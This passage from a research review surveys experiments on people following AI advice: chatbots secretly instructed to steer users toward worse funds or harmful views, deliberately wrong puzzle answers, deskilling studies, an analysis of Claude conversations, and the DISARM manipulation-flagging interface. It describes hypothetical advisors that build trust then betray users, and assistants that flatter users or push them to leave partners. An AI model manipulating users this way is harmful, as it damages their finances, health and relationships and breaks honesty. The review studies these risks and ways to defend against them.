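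In the experiment with 233 people, similarly few seemed to notice the chatbot's influence. In the financial situations, 5 of the 38 people with the secretly instructed chatbot wrote comments suggesting they had noticed. When the chatbot also had the list of tactics, 11 of 38 did, so the tactics may have made it easier to spot without making it clearly more effective. In the emotional situations, the corresponding numbers were only 3 of 37 and 4 of 41. These figures probably understate how many noticed, because the researchers asked for general impressions and did not ask directly about manipulation.

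Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had some reason to be alert, since they had all agreed to take part in studies that might involve deception. Someone asking her own assistant about a savings account has not agreed to this and does not expect to be deceived. But she has much longer to notice any deception. She may see how the advice turns out, mention it to a friend, or read in the news that other people received the same recommendation.

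### Advisors that people had only just met

In all of these experiments, people used the advisor only once. Half of Salvi and colleagues' participants finished the whole study within about 11 minutes, and half of Greubel and colleagues' finished within about 14. Participants may already have trusted chatbots in general, but they had no history with this one. Many did not have much general trust either. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 72% used AI frequently or daily, yet people were more sceptical about relying on it for advice than about trusting it for information.

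Months of use might make people easier to steer, because an assistant could use its memory of someone to choose arguments that work on her, and a run of good advice would give her less reason to check. Shen and colleagues found little benefit from personalisation, but their chatbot had only a questionnaire to go on, which is a poor substitute for a year of conversations.

Long use could also protect her. She would know how the assistant normally talks and might notice a change, as many ChatGPT users did when it began to flatter them after the GPT-4o update. She would also have seen some of its recommendations turn out badly. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could either strengthen the persuasion or make people more sceptical.

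Each of these advisors had its hidden objective from the first message. None behaved well for a while and then turned on the user, as the enemy in Sobel's theory does. So the experiments don't show how much more an advisor can mislead people once it has a good record, which is what someone who already relies on an assistant most needs to know.

Researchers could measure this by giving one group an honest assistant for several weeks, to help with decisions whose results they can see. A second group would meet the same assistant only on the last day. Everyone would then receive one steered recommendation about an amount of money that matters to them. Comparing how many people in each group followed it would show how much the assistant's track record mattered. But researchers would have to win people's trust and then betray it. They could promise to refund any losses, but people who knew about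 the refund would have less reason to check the advice.

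## Experiments on following wrong advice from an honest but faulty AI

An AI can lead people into mistakes without having any hidden objective. In experiments on automation bias, most people who consulted a chatbot accepted its answer when it was wrong, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. Having a chatbot also made people more confident, even when half its answers were wrong. When the AI was right, people did much better with its help.

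### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable chatbot

In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave 1,372 people short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and collected 9,593 answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

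In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, about 14 points less (Shaw and Nave give this difference as 15).

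People opened the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where people left it closed, consulting it lowered their chance of success by about 27 percentage points when it was wrong and raised it by about 46 when it was right.

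Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using the AI as a tool while still judging the result. But they count anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, even someone who thought hard and made the same mistake. The experiments therefore clearly show that the chatbot changed people's answers, but are weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

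The chatbot also raised people's confidence, from an average of 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100 among those working alone to 77.0 among those who had it. Some of the added confidence was justified, since even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the share of correct answers from about 46% to 51%. However, people who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had misled them.

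### Deadlines, rewards and the people who resisted

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%), although Shaw and Nave had expected a deadline to make people rely on it more. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut the success rate from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among regular users of the chatbot, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right and only 12.1% of those it got wrong.

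In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without these rewards and feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

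| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even the careful group's puzzle score was about 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it. The other group lost 12 points, because they had fewer right answers to lose. The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. Knowing which one helped matters for personal advice, where the stakes may be high but feedback is slow, as when someone follows bad pension advice and may not find out for twenty years.

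People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, which is worrying when an advisor is fully trusted. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong answers. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were too. These are correlations, and people who are good at puzzles also have a better chance of spotting a wrong answer.

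### When deferring is sensible

Shaw and Nave stress that surrendering to a system is not inherently irrational, and may be the best choice if the system is better than the user. Their own figures support this. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability p. In the first experiment, the expected share of puzzles solved with it is

31.5% + 39.5% × p

If p is above about 0.36, this is higher than the 45.8% that people scored alone. For the careful group in the third experiment, p would have to be above about 0.53. Most current assistants would easily pass both thresholds on puzzles like these, although people would need much less help on questions without a trap.

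Studies that don't alter the AI's mistakes also find a net benefit. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answer. Their average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, even though the analysis led some of them to abandon a correct answer. In 59% of cases, the analysis did not change their beliefs.

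People also reject good advice. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, found both too much reliance and too little. In Ghana, for example, evaluators who screened teachers with the help of an AI did worse than the AI alone because they ignored its recommendations. The survey also cites evidence that paying people for performance makes them use algorithmic advice more, so higher stakes don't necessarily make people warier.

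### Questions people should have declined to answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Saying "I don't know" is sometimes the best response to a hard question, but the advice made people less willing to say it, whether they asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. These findings support Shaw and Nave's with a different task.

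According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. People with the AI therefore answered about 88% of the questions wrongly, compared with 29% for people without it if the accuracy figure counts the questions they declined, or 41% if it doesn't.

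Rewarding accuracy and penalising wrong answers helped only a little. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* gives the figures as 8% "I don't know" responses and 16% accuracy. The experiment shows that a confident wrong answer can remove the hesitation that might have sent someone to a better source. It cannot show that AI makes people worse at answering questions in general, as both headlines suggest, because the AI was never right.

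### Doctors and faulty advice

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

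Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, with ordinary medical resources and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three patients. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

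Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The share whose first-choice diagnosis was correct was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors did not lower the second group's scores on the three patients for whom it received sound advice, the adjusted loss on the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points.

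The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have been better off with no advice. It also had no group without training, so, as Sánchez points out, the training may have reduced the harm even though it failed to prevent it. A trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested a way of prompting them to scrutinise the advice.

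In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If the second explanation is right, doctors sometimes reject an AI's good advice, even though they accept its errors in other settings.

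### Why people accept the wrong answer

**Checking takes effort.** *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka's finding that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through what they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Someone who can't make the diagnosis herself has to find another expert to check it.

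**Fluent explanations are persuasive.** In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted which job applicants an employer would hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants knew how well each applicant's personality fitted the job, which was the most important of the three facts about each applicant. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. Participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation. They agreed with the recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw it alone, and 81.3% of the time when they also saw a short account of the AI's reasoning.

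A longer explanation had about the same effect. The increase was only four points, and people relied on the AI less once they knew what it was missing. But users often read an explanation to decide whether to believe the answer, and here it made them more willing to believe an advisor they knew was poorly informed. Digital Health Insights describes a similar result from a study in *Nature Medicine*, in which confident written explanations easily swayed lay people trying to identify skin conditions.

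Another common explanation is that people assume a machine is objective. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an experiment in which decisions affected people's earnings. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted both their own assessment and the other available information. This strong form of automation bias often reduced their own earnings and harmed other people.

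Other experiments cast doubt on whether the machine label matters so much. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice on multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. The students gave the advice about the same weight whether it was labeled "AI chatbot" or "expert", and whether it was right or wrong. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

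People's expectation that an AI will be competent might explain more of these results. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies in transcripts of a game show. They did worse with a poor AI advisor than without one, as long as they did not know how poor it was. They had expected too much of the AI. When they learned its true accuracy, they stopped relying on it unduly and returned to their unaided level.

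**Errors are rare enough that checking feels like a waste of time.** If an assistant is wrong once in 200 answers and each check takes five minutes, a user who checks everything will spend almost 17 hours for each error she finds. Most people would give up long before then, and for small decisions they would be right to. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time and people still followed it. Without feedback, they had no easy way to know how often it failed, and an error that nobody notices affects trust the same way a correct answer does.

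### From random errors to deliberate ones

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the wrong answers, so each answer was much like one that an attacker might plant. The difference lies in which decisions receive them. Three things determine how much a user can expect to lose on a decision:

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that she follows it) × (amount at stake)

Suppose she has $20,000 at stake and would follow wrong advice 80% of the time. An honest advisor that is wrong 5% of the time costs her $800 on average. A hostile advisor that has waited for this decision to mislead her costs her $16,000 on average. The experiments estimate only how often people follow wrong advice, which is the same in both cases.

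A hostile advisor might also raise the second factor by choosing its errors well. It could mislead her on questions she can't check, give the wrong answer that already seems natural to her, and avoid the repeated mistakes that helped Shaw and Nave's careful group learn to be sceptical. It could also say nothing when something is wrong. Sánchez describes a small British study in which ten mammogram readers detected a median of 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but a median of only 39% when they used an AI that had missed them.

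Deliberate persuasion doesn't necessarily do much more damage than a plain wrong answer. When Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot to promote the worse of two funds, good choices fell by about 29 points. That is close to the 27 points lost with each consultation of Shaw and Nave's chatbot when it was wrong. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but a trusting user may already be so easy to mislead that persuasion adds little.

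Laboratory experiments can also exaggerate the second factor. Someone solving puzzles for a few cents has little reason to call a friend or spend an hour checking. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that long series of similar tasks may make people complacent, and reports some evidence for this from comparing study designs. Real decisions about savings or health usually come one at a time, often with days to think and other people to ask.

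People accepted four in five wrong answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot, but evidence from medical practice suggests a much lower rate. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. However, the clinicians could see the trace and knew how to read it. A woman whose assistant tells her that her chest tightness is probably stress has neither advantage, so her chance of accepting a wrong answer may be closer to four in five.

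## Studies of habitual users: whether delegation wears down independent judgement

Nobody appears to have followed people who rely on an AI advisor for months and then tested whether they notice when it starts working against their interests. The nearest evidence is mixed. People do worse on their own straight after using an AI, and participants in one month-long study became worse at spotting fake news. But doctors who stopped using an AI after months of use did about as well as they had before they started.

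Suppose the woman with the savings account has asked her assistant about money for a year. She may have become less skilled at tasks such as comparing two funds' fees. She may have stopped checking the assistant's advice against a fund's own documents, even though she could still understand them. Or she may have lost touch with other sources and people, such as the brother-in-law she used to ask. Losing the skill matters less if she still checks and has somebody to check with. Researchers have measured skill directly and checking mostly by questionnaire. They have hardly measured contact with other people, so claims about that loss are mostly inference.

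### Doctors who use AI on some days and not others

Colonoscopy is useful for studying whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, because the same doctors often work both with and without it. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance.

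Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused without it.

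A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the many other changes that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The new patients might also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the adjustment couldn't account for differences that weren't recorded. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those initial rates were high by chance.

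Detection on the days with AI was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had the AI. Lost skill would lower detection on those days too, but so would fuller clinics or healthier patients, so this rate is not clear evidence of lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

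| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they did about as well as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five points in the experienced doctors' detection rate.

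The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That offers little reassurance to someone who consults her assistant every day because, like the Polish doctors, she is still using AI.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez, who searched the medical literature for direct evidence of deskilling, found only the Polish study.

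### Experiments that take the AI away

Random assignment deals with most of these objections. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Some worked through a series of problems with an assistant that had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The others worked without AI throughout.

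| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by asking it for answers, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone with a pretest instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The remaining difference in skipping could be due to chance.

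How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and when they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had started out about equally good at fractions.

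Participants had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on right answers. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool may skip a fraction problem out of irritation. Each experiment took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect would grow over months of use or disappear within the hour.

Longer experiments have found similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. In another experiment, by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still performed worse afterwards.

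Studies that only observe students are much harder to interpret. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) counted the messages that students learning to write proofs sent to a chatbot. Those who sent more scored lower on a later exam, even after adjustment for earlier performance and confidence in their own ability. But the less confident students had used the chatbot more. If the chatbot had no effect, but students who were falling behind sent 50 messages and scored 60 while the rest sent 10 and scored 80, heavy users would still score 20 points lower. Adjusting for earlier exams removes only part of this problem, because a student may start to struggle after those exams and so turn to the chatbot.

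All of this research tests how people perform without the AI. A person with a compromised advisor still gets confident answers from it, so unaided skill is only an indirect measure of the ability to catch its mistakes.

### Spotting fake news after a month of help

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring scepticism itself in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. They invited people to three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

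The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But on the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this drop came from mistaking fake items for real ones, while participants recognised real news as well as before. Boredom or guessing would probably have lowered accuracy on both kinds of item.

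This looks very like a loss of scepticism, but there are good reasons for caution. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The weakness may therefore appear straight after people use the AI and mostly wear off between sessions. Only 67 of the 105 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and no comparison group did the same tasks without AI. The news items also changed from session to session, so the last set of fakes may have been harder to spot.

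The participants were not habitual users either, since the study gave them only about a dozen items to discuss in a month. Trusting the chatbot was also justified, because the researchers had removed every item it got wrong.

About a quarter of participants began sceptical of the chatbot and became more confident in it, and some of them said it had taught them to spot fakes. But the group's unaided accuracy was falling at the time, so a user's sense that an assistant has sharpened her judgement is poor evidence that it has.

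### The habit of checking

Most of the evidence on whether people check AI's work is self-reported. Lee and others surveyed knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more took fewer steps to verify its work.

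*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) also describes the survey, and objects that people are poor judges of their own thinking. A single survey also can't show what causes what. Confidence may lead people to stop checking, or people who rarely check may find few errors and so remain confident. Some people may also be right to check less, if their AI is reliable at the work they give it.

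*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a better measure, a 13-item questionnaire that Lau and others developed in six studies with 1,341 people. Higher scorers checked more often and in more ways, and they judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. Giving the questionnaire to the same users every few months would show whether their habit of checking fades, which a single survey cannot show.

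AI can also improve people's judgement. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which structured work with ChatGPT helped students think critically in complex ways, and a review that linked AI use to more self-reflection when people stayed active in the exchange. *Confidence Without Competence* cites a study in which limiting the AI to low-level tasks preserved and even improved people's higher-level thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a fractions experiment like Liu and colleagues', reports that feedback on people's own thinking led them to delegate less to the assistant.

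A person who asks her assistant what a fund's fees mean, then works out for herself which fund is cheaper, may well become a better investor than she would have without it. Someone who fully trusts her assistant gets less of this benefit because she accepts its recommendation without making the comparison herself.

### What people hand over in real conversations

The largest study of everyday use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

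The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion is when the conversation could leave a user with a false belief, for example because the assistant agrees that the government is spying on them. Value judgement distortion is when a user lets the assistant decide what is right or who is to blame, for example by asking whether their partner is "toxic". Action distortion is when a user hands over a decision or a message that should express their own values, such as a break-up text.

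Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was even rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many users are affected. If severe reality distortion were spread evenly across users, someone with five conversations a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. It is probably concentrated among far fewer people, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell how many because they looked at each conversation separately.

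The exact rates are also uncertain. The classifier usually came within one level of a human rater, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could change the count a lot. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it found.

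**Authority projection**, which means treating the assistant as an authority whose judgement outranks one's own, is the finding closest to full trust. In moderate cases, users regularly said things like "you know better than me". In severe cases, some called the assistant "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Most often, people treated the assistant as an expert or mentor. The more strongly users deferred, the more often the conversation showed signs of distortion. This is only a correlation, and deferring to a good advisor can be sensible, as when patients defer to doctors.

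The measure probably misses many cases of full trust, because most people who fully trust an assistant don't say so. If the woman reads her assistant's advice, closes the app and moves her savings, her conversation may look just like that of someone who ignored the advice.

Regret was rare among people who had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. People who had sent messages written by the assistant were more likely to regret it, saying things like "it wasn't me", perhaps because they soon learn from the reply when a message is badly received, while people with a false belief may never come across anything that contradicts it. The study probably missed some regret, since people who regret following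 advice may never tell the chatbot.

Users also tended to like conversations that put them at risk. Sharma and colleagues studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly a result of the method, because the classifier used regret as one sign of such actions.

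Such ratings matter because companies can use them to adjust their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, and found that choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant took over the user's judgement. So training doesn't necessarily pass on users' taste for such replies, but this preference model didn't correct for it either.

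The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during 2025, most sharply around June. This was partly because people raised more sensitive subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models around then, but the rise was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling.

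The people giving ratings may have changed as well. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations show distortion and 400 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the share with distortion rises from 2% to almost 3% even though nobody has become more dependent. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether people defer more the longer they use an assistant.

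### Other people and other sources

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who depend on an AI for emotional support may drift away from human relationships, but they have not measured this. Sharma and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Of 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on the assistant, about a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed. Some dismissed therapy or family as no help. A single conversation can't show whether the assistant pulled them away from other people or they turned to it because they had nobody else.

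An assistant could also push people apart by taking sides. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which an AI assistant labelled someone's partner as manipulative and told the user to leave. They cite research by Cheng and others in which people became less willing to reconcile after talking to a flattering AI about a real quarrel. If the woman's assistant encourages her to stay angry with her brother-in-law, she may also lose the person most likely to question its advice about her savings.

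Some heavy users feel dependent on AI. Young adults who took part in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) attributed this to habit, efficiency and delegation, and some felt distressed when their chatbot was unavailable. But people can use AI often and still consult other sources. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed a small academic group three times over six months. Daily AI users rose from 11 of 21 respondents to 22 of 23. The number who said they thought about a problem and then searched the internet before asking ChatGPT rose from 3 to 9. People in universities have more practice than most at comparing sources, so others may not do the same.

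## Trials of warnings, disclosures and checks that help users notice

Warnings can make people much harder to manipulate. In the most successful trial, people whose chat window flagged manipulative replies moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim than people without the flags. But the flags relied on the chatbot's own record of its tactics, which a real hostile advisor would not supply. Warnings that don't need the advisor's cooperation have had smaller or less consistent effects, and some may make people reject good advice as well as bad.

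### Flagging manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat window called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marks every manipulative reply, including earlier ones, and names the kind of pressure applied (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking a tagged reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be working on the user and which hidden aim it may serve.

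Suppose the woman with the savings account asks where to move her money, and the chatbot replies that someone as sharp as her shouldn't settle for a savings account. She could click the tag, see the compliment highlighted as flattery, and read that it may be steering her towards a riskier investment.

An early version also had a permanent panel listing every tactic used so far. The 12 people who tested this version rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with a summary that users could open. The flags added little when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot's manipulation subtler for the main trial.

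That trial had 488 American participants. Each rated a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim, and rated it again. Ratings moved towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points among the 250 people with an ordinary chat window and 3.3 points among the 238 with DISARM. The shift with DISARM was not much more than the 1.4 points that Shen and colleagues found with a chatbot that had no hidden aim, although their topics and main model were different.

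Given the margin of error, DISARM may have removed anywhere from about half of the chatbot's influence to all of it. Individuals also varied a great deal. If their shifts followed a bell curve, about 38% of people with DISARM still moved 10 points or more towards the harmful aim, compared with 58% without it. Some of that movement is noise, because people rarely give the same rating twice. People who have just read that a chatbot is pushing a view may also report less agreement because they think the researchers expect it.

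DISARM also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of its ethics. People's confidence in their own final ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups.

At the end, the researchers told all participants what the chatbot had been trying to do. Both groups then reported less trust in AI assistants in general. The DISARM group's trust fell further on only one of four questions, which asked whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind. So the flags probably did little extra damage to trust in AI.

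### Where the flags came from

Before writing each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one aim, and DISARM displayed that choice to the user. This was a sensible way to test whether accurate warnings help, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce accurate warnings about an uncooperative advisor.

Smith and colleagues tested whether a language model could label replies as people do, and the results were poor. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and then the model labelled them using only the text. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.352 to 0.486 between the two researchers, but only from 0.010 to 0.106 between the model and the researchers.

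If each rater flagged half of the replies, any two raters would agree on 50 out of 100 by chance. The two humans would agree on about 68 to 74, and the model would agree with them on only about 51 to 55. The humans' modest agreement suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself, since it is often unclear whether a compliment is flattery or just politeness.

Even a much better detector could give mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 200 is manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag 4 and wrongly flag about 50, so a user would soon learn to ignore it.

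The chatbot's own plan is also a poor source of warnings outside the laboratory. A provider that steers its users could read the plan but has no reason to show it to them. If an outsider has hijacked the assistant, an honest provider might find signs of this in the assistant's reasoning, and Smith and colleagues suggest using such signals to stop a manipulative reply before it reaches the user. A misaligned advisor that flatters people because of its training may have no manipulative plan to find.

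### What people did after the warning

The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent to the chatbot. Some messages fell into more than one category.

| What the person did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% |
| Argued with what the chatbot said | 28.4% |
| Tried to change how it answered | 24.0% |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% |
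| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |

These figures include the first three messages of each conversation, which people sent before the notice appeared, so they probably understate how much people resisted once they knew. Still, people challenged the content of the advice about six times as often as the reasons behind it. Only 1.1% of messages demanded sources or proof, while 5.5% asked for another point of view and 11.8% asked for specifics. Some requests for specifics could make things worse, because asking a chatbot that promotes risky investments to name particular stocks gives it another chance to promote them.

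People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. The correlation was 0.28, so resistance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how far people moved. The link may not be causal, since people who are hard to persuade probably argue more anyway.

The safest response may have been to leave, but participants had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like DISARM could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. For severe manipulation, they suggest switching to another assistant, asking a source that isn't an AI, or stopping altogether.

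### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do
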